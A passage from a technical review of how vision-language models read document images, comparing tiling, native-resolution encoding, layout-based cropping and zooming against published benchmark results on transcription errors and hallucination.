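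The improvement with four tiles, from 78.6 to 81.9, is harder to interpret because the model could have recognized more of the objects present or invented fewer absent ones. If it wrongly said yes to 10% of absent objects both with and without tiles, a rise in recall from 71% to 76% would produce the whole gain. If recall instead stayed at 80%, the share of absent objects that it invented would have fallen from 24% to 15%. The paper suggests that detail from the tiles reduces hallucination, but its scores are also consistent with no reduction.

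Adding a global view to nine tiles raised F1 from 33.0 to 77.0, still slightly below the untiled version. Each of the nine tiles shows only a small part of the photograph, so a large object may appear whole only in the global view. With four tiles, the global view made almost no difference, a small exception to the paper's claim that it helped on every test.

The experiment covers one combination of encoder and language model, trained once per setting, so a three-point difference could partly be due to chance in training. The tests also consist mostly of photographs and diagrams, so they don't show whether tiling reduces misreading on a page of print.

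### Thumbnails too small to read

A thumbnail is useful for a photograph because it shows the whole scene, but it may be useless for a page of small print. Zhao and colleagues argue that this helps explain why InternVL3.5 did badly on VTCBench. When the model shrinks a page from 896 to 448 pixels, the text becomes an unreadable grey texture, and the 256 tokens that represent the thumbnail, a fifth of the total, are wasted.

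The thumbnail probably is a waste of tokens on these pages, but that can't explain most of the gap. These are the results for retrieval from texts of 1,000 tokens, when every model received identical pages in 12-pixel type:

| Model | Tokens for a full page | Tokens without the thumbnail | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1,280 | 1,024 | 23.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1,280 | 1,024 | 21.6 |
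| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 784 | 784 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 | 630 | 560 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,032 | 1,032 | 100.0 |

Even without its thumbnail, InternVL3.5 uses as many tokens as Qwen2.5-VL. Its tiles also show the page at its original size, and each token covers 28 by 28 pixels in both models. The two models therefore receive the same text at the same scale and density, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored more than three times as high. Qwen3-VL-8B scored even higher with fewer tokens.

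In retrieval, InternVL3.5-8B scored 51.4% on the more varied pages of VTCBench-Wild but no more than 23.6% at any length on the plain pages. The thumbnail takes up the same share of the tokens in both tests, so it can't explain the difference. Larger type on many of the VTCBench-Wild pages probably helped, though Zhao and colleagues also used a different prompt.

The cuts are another possible cause. When a square page is split into four, the vertical cut runs through every full line of text, so the decoder receives the two halves of each line in different tiles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Zhao and colleagues also count as a tiled model based on Google's documentation, got every answer right at this length. Its score fell to 53.6% on texts of 2,000 tokens, but the perfect score suggests that a tiled model can still find a sentence on a dense page.

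The evidence for GPT-5 is even less certain. OpenAI charges a fixed 70 tokens per image on top of the tile tokens, and Zhao and colleagues guess that these represent a thumbnail. If so, the thumbnail accounts for only 11% of the total tokens. GPT-5 also shrinks the page to 768 pixels before cutting it into tiles, which reduces 12-pixel letters to about 10 pixels. In the font-size experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's retrieval score dropped clearly between those two sizes, so the smaller type may have hurt GPT-5 more than the thumbnail did.

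The simplest test would be to run InternVL3.5 on the same pages with and without its thumbnail, ideally after training a version that never had one. Zhao and colleagues did neither, saying only that the wasted tokens likely contribute to the poor results. Differences in training could easily matter more. Like Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 also tended to refuse VTCBench's reasoning questions, which suggests that some of its low scores are unrelated to how it processes images.

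### Tiling against encoding the whole image

The main alternative to tiling is native-resolution encoding, in which the encoder accepts images of different sizes and processes each one whole. The Qwen models do this. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, increasing the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels multiplied Qwen's token count by 34 to 88 and InternVL's by a median of 1.22. Users can therefore expect a Qwen model to use the extra detail in a sharper scan, but an InternVL model often can't use it.

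A fair comparison would train the same encoder and decoder with and without tiling, and give both versions the same number of visual tokens per image. InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL have nearly equal token counts on VTCBench, but the models differ in almost everything else.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* compares the two approaches within one project, though not with equal token counts. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model for cybersecurity that has to read hexdumps, which are dense displays of the raw bytes in a file. Each row starts with an address, a string of digits and letters. The developers tried three ways of encoding a hexdump of 1,024 by 768 pixels:

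| Method | Size after resizing | Visual tokens | Original pixels per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, original encoder | 384 × 384 | 729 | 1,079 |
| Four tiles, original encoder | 768 × 768 in total | 2,916 | 270 |
| Whole image, encoder from another model | 1,036 × 756 | 999 | 787 |

Tiling raised the score on a test of single-character recognition from 0.608 to 0.860. But the tiled model never read an address correctly, while the model with the replacement encoder read 81% correctly with about a third as many tokens. If an address has eight characters, as is common, and errors are independent, a model that gets each character right 86% of the time should get about 30% of addresses right (0.86⁸). So blurred characters don't seem to fully explain why the tiled model got no addresses right.

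This is good evidence that more visual tokens don't guarantee better reading, but weak evidence against tiling. The replacement encoder was trained differently and received characters that were 35% wider, because the original encoder squeezes each tile into a square. The paper attributes the gap to the encoder and limits its conclusion to this amount of training.

Larger models show a much smaller difference on real documents. Wei and colleagues list results for InternVL3-78B, which uses tiles, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which doesn't. These are their edit distances on English pages:

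| Model | Tokens per page | Text | Formulas | Tables | Reading order | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-78B | 6,790 | 0.117 | 0.380 | 0.279 | 0.095 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3,949 | 0.092 | 0.315 | 0.341 | 0.106 | 0.214 |

Overall, the two models performed almost equally well, though the tiled model needed 1.7 times as many tokens. It made more errors in plain text but fewer in tables and reading order, where one would expect cutting up the image to do the most damage. These results make it hard to argue that InternVL's failure on VTCBench is a general consequence of tiling.

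Developers still build tiled models. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) trains models that split an image into up to twelve tiles and add a thumbnail, using 243 tokens for each. An image that uses the full grid takes 3,159 tokens, more than three-quarters of the 4,096-token limit used for most of the training.

### What the large companies document

The documentation for the latest commercial models has mostly moved away from tiles. OpenAI counts images for GPT-6 Astra in patches of 32 by 32 pixels that cover the whole image, then multiplies the count by 1.2 to get the number of tokens it bills. It still lists a rule based on 512-pixel tiles for older models such as GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Anthropic counts one visual token for every 28 by 28 pixels, and *Vision*, its guide to image input for Claude, doesn't mention tiles.

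An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, a common setting for documents, measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. The sizes and token counts below, calculated for this scan from each model's published rules, show how much those rules differ.

| Model | Tokens for the 896-pixel page | A4 scan after resizing | Tokens for the A4 scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 1,280 | 896 × 1,344 | 1,792 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, tiled | 656 | 1,280 × 1,920 | 856 |
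| GPT-5 | 630 | 768 × 1,086 | 910 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,024 | about 1,623 × 2,296 | about 4,756 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 941 | 2,480 × 3,508 | 10,296 |

GPT-5 shrinks the scan to less than a third of its original width, so splitting the page before uploading it could recover a lot of detail. Claude shrinks it to about 65% of the original width. GPT-6 Astra keeps every pixel by default, so splitting the scan would recover no detail. Any benefit would have to come from something else, such as less competing text or shorter outputs.

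Google's documentation is harder to interpret. *Image understanding* says that Gemini divides larger images into tiles and uses 258 tokens for each. To estimate the number of tiles, it divides the image's shorter side by 1.5 and counts how many squares with sides of that length are needed to cover the image. The 896-pixel page needs four, or 1,032 tokens. However, Google's *Media resolution* says that Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 use at most 280, 560, 1,120 or 2,240 tokens per image, depending on the setting, with a default of 1,120. For the older Gemini 2.5, it lists 256 tokens plus "Pan & Scan", or about 2,048 in total. The name suggests that the model also looks at separate parts of the image.

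These documents explain how the companies resize images and charge for them, which may not match what happens inside the encoder. A company could charge by the patch while its model still processes the image in separate windows.

Google also advises that PDF reading quality usually stops improving at 560 tokens per page. For a page of 2,000 text tokens, that would be a compression ratio of about 3.6, denser than most VTCBench pages. But at this setting Gemini also receives any digital text stored in the PDF, so it may not have to read the page image at all. The advice may not apply to scans, which often have no such text.

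OpenAI recommends enlarging small text. Anthropic also says text should be legible, but warns against cropping out important context just to make it larger. A fixed grid can't be adjusted to preserve that context, because its cuts don't depend on what is on the page.

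## Cutting a page along its layout and transcribing each part

A system can avoid cutting through a table or a line of print by locating them first. Layout analysis finds the blocks of a page, labels each one as a paragraph, table or formula, and puts them in reading order. The system can then crop each block, transcribe it separately and join the transcripts. On the imaginary invoice, the list of goods would be a single crop, so "hinges" and £450.00 would stay in the same row. Each crop also gets its own output, unlike tiles inside a model, so no transcript has to be very long.

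### Two passes over one page

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MinerU2.5*, describe a small model of 1.2 billion parameters that does both jobs:

1. It looks at a thumbnail of the page, resized to 1,036 by 1,036 pixels whatever the page's shape, and lists the blocks with their positions and types.
2. Software cuts each block out of the original, full-size image.
3. The same model transcribes each crop, with a prompt that fits its type, such as "Table Recognition:".
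4. Software joins the transcripts in reading order.

The thumbnail takes 37 × 37, or 1,369, visual tokens. If the page is an A4 scan at 300 dots per inch, the letters on the thumbnail shrink to 42% of their width and 30% of their height. Paragraph boundaries are still visible at that size, but small print may be unreadable. A paragraph that measures 1,120 by 560 pixels in the scan covers about 99 visual tokens of the thumbnail. As a full-size crop, it gets 40 × 20, or 800, visual tokens, so the compression ratio r falls to about an eighth of its value on the thumbnail.

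A crop can use at most 2,048 visual tokens, or about 1.6 million pixels, and the system shrinks anything larger. A table that fills the whole A4 scan would shrink to about 43% of its width. Cropping helps little with a page like the one in the Treasury accounts, where a dense table fills nearly the whole page.

Most pages have a lot of blank space, and skipping it saves computation. In *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimate that content fills about 39% of the area of a presentation slide and 60% of a newspaper page. They count an average of 3,256 visual tokens per page for MinerU2.5, compared with 5,626 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 7,277 for InternVL3.5, which both encode the blank areas.

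### Separate detectors and photographed pages

PaddleOCR-VL, Cui and colleagues' system from Baidu, uses separate models for layout analysis and transcription. An object detector, a small network that marks boxes directly on an image, finds the blocks, and an added component predicts their reading order. A vision-language model with 0.9 billion parameters then reads the crops. MinerU2.5 writes the position of each block as text, one token at a time, and Cui and colleagues argue that such coordinates can drift on crowded pages. The developers of PaddleOCR-VL can retrain either part without changing the other, but the vision-language model can't recover a block that the detector missed.

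Rectangular crops work well on flat pages, but on a photograph of a creased or tilted sheet, a box around one paragraph may include part of the next. *Dolphin-v2* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore first classifies each page as digital or photographed. It crops a digital page into blocks of 21 possible types and transcribes a photographed page whole.

Feng and colleagues tested Dolphin-v2 on 160 pages that they had printed and photographed with phones. Its average edit distance was 0.039, against 0.180 for PaddleOCR-VL and 0.350 for MinerU2.5. A version trained without the decision between page types scored 0.187. Cropping alone doesn't seem to explain the worse scores. MonkeyOCR, which also crops, scored 0.077, about the same as Qwen2.5-VL-7B reading whole pages (0.079), while dots.ocr, which also reads whole pages, scored 0.202. Training on photographs probably matters a great deal,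 and Feng and colleagues had generated 200,000 artificial ones for Dolphin-v2.

The gap was also smaller on DocPTBench, a test of photographed documents that Feng and colleagues did not build. On English text, Dolphin-v2 had an edit distance of 0.215, PaddleOCR-VL 0.294 and MinerU2.5 0.370. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, did much better than all three, at 0.098. Feng and colleagues also show that Dolphin-v2 misclassified some only slightly distorted photographs as digital pages and cropped them.

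### Loops in nineteenth-century newspapers

*Reading the unreadable* (Bourne, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that splitting a page into smaller pieces prevents a type of hallucination. The goal was to transcribe the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition (NCSE), a collection of about 84,000 pages from six British periodicals. A layout detector drew boxes around the articles and headings, a set of rules tidied the boxes, and Pixtral 12B, a vision-language model from Mistral, transcribed the text in each box.

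The rules mattered because the detector had been trained on modern documents. On the Northern Star, a newspaper with very large pages, its boxes covered a median of only 79% of the printed area, and Pixtral would not have transcribed any text outside them. Stretching the boxes and filling the gaps in each column raised the median to 100% but made the boxes overlap more.

Bourne tested Pixtral on two sets of images. One was BLN600, a collection of 600 newspaper articles, mostly about crime. The other came from 31 randomly chosen NCSE pages, which Bourne divided by hand into 358 images of articles and paragraphs. Neither set contains whole pages, so the experiment tested whether it helps to split an article already cut from its page.

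Newspaper articles are often long and narrow, and Bourne suspected that extreme shapes might cause Pixtral to make errors. Bourne tested Pixtral on each image uncut, and also cut into pieces that were square, 1.5 times as long as wide, or twice as long as wide. Neighbouring pieces overlapped by 20% so that the text could be rejoined. Bourne also tried straightening tilted images first.

On the uncut images, the mean character error rate was far above the median in both sets. Pixtral read most articles almost perfectly, but on a few it repeated the same words until it reached its output limit, or simply remarked that the image looked like a newspaper. The error rates of such transcripts can reach thousands of percent. The same pattern appears when Bourne compares models on the NCSE images:

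| Model | Median character error rate | Mean character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 1% | 27% |
| Pixtral Large (124 billion parameters) | 1% | 6% |
| GOT, a small transcription model | 6% | 125% |

One bad transcript can produce a gap between the mean and the median like Pixtral 12B's. Suppose 357 of the 358 transcripts have an error rate of 1% and the last one loops until its rate is 9,300%. The median is still 1%, but the mean is (357 × 1 + 9,300) / 358, or 27%. A rate that high is plausible, since GOT repeated a garbled line about the House of Commons until its error rate reached 3,497% on one short paragraph from the Northern Star.

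The median error rate describes a typical article but doesn't reflect the loops at all, while the mean depends mostly on how long the model was allowed to repeat itself. The share of transcripts with serious errors is more informative than either. Across both sets, 4% of Pixtral 12B's transcripts (about 38 of 958) had an error rate of 10% or more, compared with 2% of Pixtral Large's.

Cutting the articles into smaller pieces lowered the mean much more than the median, as we would expect if cutting mainly prevented loops. For the full collection, Bourne chose pieces 1.5 times as long as they were wide, but gives the averages for each shape only in a chart. Straightening helped on BLN600 but not clearly on the NCSE images, so Bourne left it out.

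Cutting the BLN600 articles into pieces probably also showed the model larger print. An overlap of 20% should add about a quarter to the total area, and so to the token count. On the NCSE images, square pieces used 19% more tokens than the uncut images (2,635 against 2,210), which is close to that. On BLN600, they used more than three times as many (8,950 against 2,740), most likely because the software had been shrinking the larger uncut articles to fit Pixtral's limits. Magnification could then account for some of the improvement on BLN600, but probably for little of it on the NCSE images.

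Using Pixtral Large also stopped the repetition loops, though at the time it cost 13 times as much per input token and 40 times as much per output token. Bourne's experiment is good evidence that a small model from 2024 loops less on smaller pieces of a newspaper page. It provides little evidence about wrong names and numbers, because these errors hardly affect either average.

### Eighty-three million crops in Boston

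*Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, August 2026) describes a later, much larger project that relied on the same idea. Working with Boston Public Library, the team transcribed 1,473,635 scans of newspapers from 1795 to 1930. A detector divided the scans into 83.1 million crops, about 56 per scan. Each crop is a picture or an unbroken run of text, so a headline stays with its article. The project then ran every crop through both Tesseract, a traditional text-recognition system, and dots.mocr, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters.

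The team trained the detector on scans with boxes that people had drawn or checked, and tested it on 153 other scans. Its precision was 0.927, so about 7% of the boxes it drew were wrong, and its recall was 0.910, so it missed 9% of the true ones. The detector may do worse on the collection as a whole, because the test scans had only about 20 true boxes each.

When the detector misses a box, a neighbouring box may still cover the same print. On average, the crops covered 89% of a scan. The team measured an uncovered margin of 2.6% to 3.6% of the scan on each side, and a 3% margin on every side would leave 1 − 0.94², or about 12%, of the area uncovered. Margins can therefore account for nearly all of the uncovered area, so the detector is unlikely to have skipped large areas of print.

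The project's size shows that the method is practical, but not that cropping makes transcripts more accurate, because Cargnelutti and colleagues did not publish a controlled comparison of full scans and crops. They chose the method after preliminary tests in which vision-language models gave promising but inconsistent results on full scans and seemed to do much worse on dense ones. They also cite Bourne's loops as support. Cost was another reason, since they estimate that having one of the most capable commercial models write the text would have cost $250,000 to $800,000.

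Their comparison of the two programs counts words and tokens but doesn't measure errors. The vision-language model produced 16.3 billion tokens and Tesseract produced 14.7 billion. Some of the extra text is surely print that Tesseract couldn't read, but invented or repeated words would also raise the count.

Cargnelutti and colleagues report that dots.mocr can still hallucinate and loop after cropping. If only one crop in 10,000 set off a loop, the collection would contain about 8,300 loops. They also show a damaged advertisement for storage rooms in which the model correctly restored missing letters, and warn that filling in text this way can also produce errors. Publishing the Tesseract transcript alongside the model's gives researchers a partial check, because Tesseract rarely invents a whole word or sentence. A name that appears only in the model's transcript is worth checking against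 the scan.

### What the leaderboards compare

Developers of cropping systems say their method reduces hallucination, but the main evidence for these systems is their scores on transcription tests, which don't count hallucinations separately. Niu and colleagues, for example, write that their method "effectively mitigates the common hallucination problem" in vision-language models. The claim is reasonable, since crops give the model larger print, less competing text and less to transcribe at a time.

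The usual test is OmniDocBench, a set of 1,355 pages from nine types of document. Its overall score is

overall = [100 × (1 − text edit distance) + table score + formula score] / 3

The table and formula scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the output matches the correct version. An omitted paragraph, an invented one and a badly formatted table all lower the result.

Among systems that crop the page, MinerU2.5 scored 90.7 and PaddleOCR-VL 92.6. Among models that read the whole page, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 89.2 and dots.ocr 88.4. The cropping systems lead narrowly, but the systems also differ in training data, size and image resolution. The original Dolphin also crops its pages and scored only 74.7, so two cropping systems can differ by much more than the best cropping system differs from the best whole-page model.

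Cui and colleagues show how much resolution alone can matter. They ran PaddleOCR-VL with three limits on the size of the images it reads, without retraining it:

| Largest image (pixels) | Visual tokens per page | Text edit distance | Table score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235,200 | 1,898 | 0.035 | 87.9 | 91.6 |
| 392,000 | 2,259 | 0.035 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| 627,200 | 2,561 | 0.035 | 90.5 | 92.6 |

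Higher resolution raised the overall score by a point, almost entirely because table transcription improved. Transcription of ordinary text did not improve, so the lowest resolution was apparently enough to read it.

### One model on whole pages and on crops

A better test would give the same model both whole pages and crops. *Dolphin* (2025) comes closest. The paper compares two ways of transcribing a block that the model has already located. The model gets either a crop of the block or the whole page with the block's coordinates. On 210 pages, many of them with tables and formulas, the edit distance was 0.103 with crops and 0.185 with coordinates. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.128 for the full system on the same pages, so cropping lowered the error by either 44% or 31%.

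The model had to write the same text in both cases, so shorter outputs can't explain the difference, but larger print might. Dolphin resizes a page so that its longer side is 896 pixels, which would shrink an A4 scan to about a quarter of its original size, whereas the crops come from the original image. When given coordinates, the model also had to find the block before reading it, which the paper describes as the main difficulty.

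Part of the benefit of layout analysis may come from the labels on the blocks. Keeping the crops but replacing the specific prompts with "Read text in the image" raised the edit distance to 0.161. In one example, the model mistook a table for a formula when given the general prompt, but transcribed it correctly when given the prompt for tables.

Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *GutenOCR*, report error rates for pages and for regions on the English part of Fox, the document collection that DeepSeek's developers used. At first sight, reading a smaller area looks disastrous:

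| Model | Whole page, character error rate | One region, character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.5% | 16.3% |
| olmOCR-2 | 1.8% | 69.7% |
| PaddleOCR-VL, without its detector | 3.7% | 87.6% |
| GutenOCR-3B | 13.8% | 5.3% |

However, the models never received a crop. In the region test, they got the whole page and the coordinates of a box, as in Dolphin's second method, and most had not learned to read only the text inside a box. GutenOCR had, because Heidenreich and colleagues trained it to. It scored poorly on whole pages mostly because it wrote nearly all the right words in a different order from the reference. The table is a reason not to replace crops with an instruction to read one part of the page, but it doesn't show whether cropping helps.

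PaddleOCR-VL's reader normally works on crops, but it also transcribed these fairly simple pages well when given them whole (3.7%).

Results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B from two papers allow a more useful comparison between reading whole pages and reading cropped blocks. Niu and colleagues report the model's edit distances on whole OmniDocBench pages. Cui and colleagues had it read 17,148 text blocks cropped from the same pages, using the boxes supplied with the benchmark. Both papers also report results for MinerU2.5, but that model always crops, so its "whole page" results already include its own layout analysis.

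| Document | Qwen, whole page | Qwen, separate blocks | MinerU2.5, whole page | MinerU2.5, separate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 0.238 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.056 |
| Magazines | 0.096 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.147 |
| Academic papers | 0.080 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.089 |
| Textbooks | 0.115 | 0.084 | 0.050 | 0.234 |
| Notes | 0.123 | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.142 |
| Books | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.111 |
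| Slides | 0.042 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| Financial reports | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| Exam papers | 0.068 | 0.195 | 0.068 | 0.194 |

Qwen's error on newspapers fell by about three-quarters, to nearly the same level as MinerU2.5's. It also fell by two-thirds or more on magazines and academic papers. Splitting the page into blocks helped little or not at all on books, slides and financial reports, and it made the error much worse on exam papers.

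The two measures are not quite equivalent because the block results are averaged over blocks, so a misread page number presumably counts as much as a misread paragraph. MinerU2.5 did worse on the separate blocks in every category, which suggests that this scoring is stricter or that the test didn't suit the model. More lenient scoring is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen's improvement on newspapers.

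Part of that improvement probably comes from fewer omissions. Giving the model each block in turn prevents it from skipping an article or losing its place between columns, as it can when reading a whole newspaper page. The boxes were also correct from the start, which no detector can guarantee. These results support cropping on crowded pages with several columns, but they can't show how much of the gain came from fewer invented words.

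GOT provides similar but weaker evidence. *Dolphin* reports that GOT's edit distance on English pages from Fox fell from 0.035 for whole pages to 0.018 for separate paragraphs, but rose slightly on Chinese pages, from 0.038 to 0.045. None of these comparisons keeps the size of the letters fixed or separates invented text from missing text. A test that does both is still needed to settle whether splitting the page reduces hallucination.

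### The case for reading the whole page

A cropping system has to get both the layout and the text right. Adapting it to a new kind of document may mean labelling blocks and reading order by hand as well as transcribing pages. Taghadouini and colleagues argue for LightOnOCR-2, the transcription model whose loops they reduced by training, on these grounds. It reads a whole page at once, at up to 1,540 pixels on the longer side, and can be trained on just pages with correct transcripts.

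Taghadouini and colleagues compared it with other systems on olmOCR-Bench, which checks each transcript for specific things, such as whether a sentence is present or two passages are in the right order. They left out the category for headers and footers, which rewards a model for omitting them. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Reads | Several columns | Long, tiny text | Old scans | Overall |
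|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR-2 | Whole page | 84.8 | 91.4 | 42.2 | 83.2 |
| Chandra | Whole page | 81.2 | 92.3 | 50.4 | 81.7 |
| olmOCR-2 | Whole page | 84.3 | 81.4 | 48.3 | 80.4 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Crops | 79.9 | 85.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 |
| MinerU2.5 | Crops | 78.2 | 83.5 | 33.7 | 72.2 |

The MinerU2.5 results come from Niu and colleagues, averaged without headers and footers. Taghadouini and colleagues list a lower total of 70.4. Niu and colleagues also scored the two mathematics categories by a different method, so MinerU2.5's overall score isn't strictly comparable.

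The whole-page models did well even on multi-column pages and tiny text, where cropping should help most. Two of them beat both cropping systems on tiny text. LightOnOCR-2 had some advantage because its reinforcement learning rewarded it for passing the same kind of checks on artificial documents, but its overall score was already higher than either cropping system's before that stage.

The order is reversed on an earlier version of OmniDocBench, so which approach looks better depends a good deal on the test. For English pages, LightOnOCR-2 had an overall edit distance of 0.146, MinerU2.5 0.111 and PaddleOCR-VL 0.105. The gap was wider for Chinese pages, at 0.263 against 0.174 and 0.126, which is unsurprising because LightOnOCR-2 was trained mainly on European languages. Taghadouini and colleagues correctly point out that edit distance penalises harmless differences in formatting, but that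 doesn't explain why their preferred test should be trusted more on misread words.

dots.ocr, which finds the layout and writes the text in a single output, may be the strongest evidence that cropping isn't essential. On the newer OmniDocBench, its text edit distance was 0.048, against 0.047 for MinerU2.5. On newspapers it was 0.067 against 0.054, so cropping still had a small advantage on the densest pages. The general models in the same comparison did far worse on newspapers, at 0.135 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.625 for GPT-4o and 0.640 for InternVL3.5. These general models are all from 2025 or earlier, and the tiled ones shrank large pages heavily. A model like GPT-6 Astra, which keeps every pixel of an A4 scan, might lose much less by reading the page whole.

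Cropping doesn't always save time either. On a single Nvidia H100 chip, Taghadouini and colleagues measured 5.71 pages per second for LightOnOCR-2, 2.14 for PaddleOCR-VL and 0.88 for dots.ocr. LightOnOCR-2, which reads whole pages, was more than twice as fast as PaddleOCR-VL, which crops them and has about the same number of parameters.

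## Answering questions from selected regions

Transcribing a whole page is wasteful when someone needs only one figure from it. A model can instead look at a reduced copy of the page, choose the region likely to hold the answer, and read only that region at full size. Methods that do this give the model a separate image of the region, whereas AGAR enlarges words on the intact page. The model can request another image if the first isn't enough to answer the question.

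### Zooming in

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, trained two Qwen models to zoom in four steps:

1. The model gets the question and a copy of the image, reduced to fit a pixel limit.
2. It either answers or writes the coordinates of a box.
3. Software cuts that box out of the full-size original, resizes it to fit the same limit, and adds it to the conversation.
4. The model returns to step 2, with at most six zooms.

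Shrinking a 45-megapixel photograph to one megapixel reduces every object to about 15% of its original width in pixels (√(1/45)). Cropping a box that covers 1/45 of the original photograph keeps the objects inside it at full size and uses the same number of visual tokens as the shrunken photograph.

Zooming doesn't require special training. Lin and colleagues gave the same tool to a Qwen3.5-9B that hadn't been trained to use it, and also tested ZoomEye, a training-free method that divides an image into smaller and smaller regions and searches them for evidence. V* and HR-Bench contain multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. HallusionBench tests whether a model follows the image when common knowledge or an optical illusion suggests a different answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a limit of one megapixel per image for V* and HR-Bench.

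| Method | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no zoom | 74.9 | 64.9 | 60.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, zoom without training | 83.8 | 76.9 | 70.6 | 73.2 |
| ViRA-9B, the same model trained to zoom | 92.0 | 87.5 | 84.7 | 79.6 |
| ZoomEye with Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.7 | 71.9 | 67.5 | 67.4 |

ZoomEye's row is not comparable with the others because it uses an older model. ZoomEye also used far more computation, about 393,000 tokens for three images compared with ViRA-9B's 16,000 on a harder test. *CVSearch* (2026), a newer training-free method, raised InternVL2.5-8B's score by 11.0 points to 77.0% on HR-Bench 4K and by 20.2 points to 77.6% on HR-Bench 8K.

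HR-Bench also shows roughly how much a well-chosen crop helps. Its 4K version consists of the 8K photographs cropped around the objects in the questions, according to *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* (2026). Without zooming, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.7 points higher on these crops than on the full 8K photographs at the same pixel limit.

Higher accuracy on large photographs didn't reliably mean fewer hallucinations. Lin and colleagues tested five open models with and without the zoom tool. With it, four improved on V* at one megapixel, but on HallusionBench three got worse, one gained 0.3 points and one gained 7.5. Most HallusionBench images are smaller than a megapixel, so zooming can recover little detail. HallusionBench scores also measure only accuracy, and a wrong answer may come from faulty inference rather than hallucination.

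### Finding the evidence without reading it

In one of Lin and colleagues' photographs, a woman in the street holds up a TV remote as if taking a picture. DeepEyes, an earlier model trained to zoom, zoomed in on the whole remote and wrote that "the zoomed-in image confirms that the person is holding a smartphone". When the researchers gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". The crop was therefore legible, and the model had based its first answer on what people usually hold in that pose.

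An ordinary test would not reveal this habit, because most people in that pose hold a smartphone. Lin and colleagues therefore made three versions of each photograph, differing only in one small object, and counted a set as solved only if the model answered all three correctly. A model that always answers "smartphone" solves none. If a model ignores the object and guesses with the same probabilities each time, the probabilities it gives the three correct answers add up to at most 1, so its chance of solving the set is at most (1/3)³, or 3.7%.

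At one megapixel, Qwen3.5-9B solved 2.2% of the 762 sets without zooming and 26.2% with the untrained tool. ViRA-9B solved 46.9% and ZoomEye 14.6%. The questions are multiple-choice, so a model that can't make out the object still has to pick an answer.

The usual training rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct reading. Lin and colleagues' method maximises

J = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + λ p₁p₂p₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the model's chances of answering each version correctly, and λ is 0.5. The last term gives improvement on version 1 a weight of 1 + λp₂p₃. The weight is 1.32 if the model gets each of the other two versions right 80% of the time, and 1 if its chance on either one is zero. The method compares each attempt only with other attempts on the same version, so a model that always answers "smartphone" gets no credit when that answer is correct.

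With the largest images each model accepts, this training solved 63.3% of the sets, compared with 58.7% without the last term. The final crop contained the object equally often in both cases, so the term seems to have improved reading the crop rather than finding the object. A standard method that trained on each version separately did better at one megapixel (50.2% compared with 46.9%), but its model zoomed two to three times per image instead of once.

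Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, question whether the crops matter. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to request and receive crops, and another to make the same requests but receive only a line of text saying the image had been skipped. The copy that received crops scored 78.5% on V* and 64.4% on HR-Bench 8K, while the copy that received only text scored 78.0% and 67.5%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the useful part of zooming is the text the model writes when it decides where to look.

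That conclusion may hold only where zooming wasn't needed. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering directly, scored 80.6% on V* and 68.6% on HR-Bench 8K, higher than either trained version. In Lin and colleagues' photographs, the object is at most 13 pixels long in the one-megapixel copy, and the model can't work out from the text of a request which of three objects is there. So the rise from 2.2% to 26.2% with the zoom tool must come largely from the crops.

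### When the first crop misses the answer

Suppose someone asks for the total on the invoice from the earlier examples. The model puts its box slightly too high and too narrow, so the crop shows the hinges at £450.00 and the door closers at £408.00 but leaves out the brackets and the printed total. The model adds the two amounts and answers £858.00. It read and added both figures correctly, but the total on the invoice is £1,358.00.

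The model could avoid this mistake when it decides whether to look again. The reduced copy shows that the table extends beyond the box, and nothing in the crop is labelled "total". A second, larger box would include the printed total. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help, because the model used the wrong rows and £858.00 is their correct sum.

Misses like this may be common. Shao and colleagues cite a finding that only 57% of crops contained the target object. Suppose that a model answers correctly 95% of the time when the crop contains the evidence and 40% of the time when it has to guess. Its accuracy with one crop is

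0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.40 = 71%

If the model detected every miss and tried once more with the same probabilities, accuracy would rise to 85%. But the one-crop model already answers correctly without evidence 17% of the time (0.43 × 0.40), and a test that checks only answers would count those cases as successful reading.

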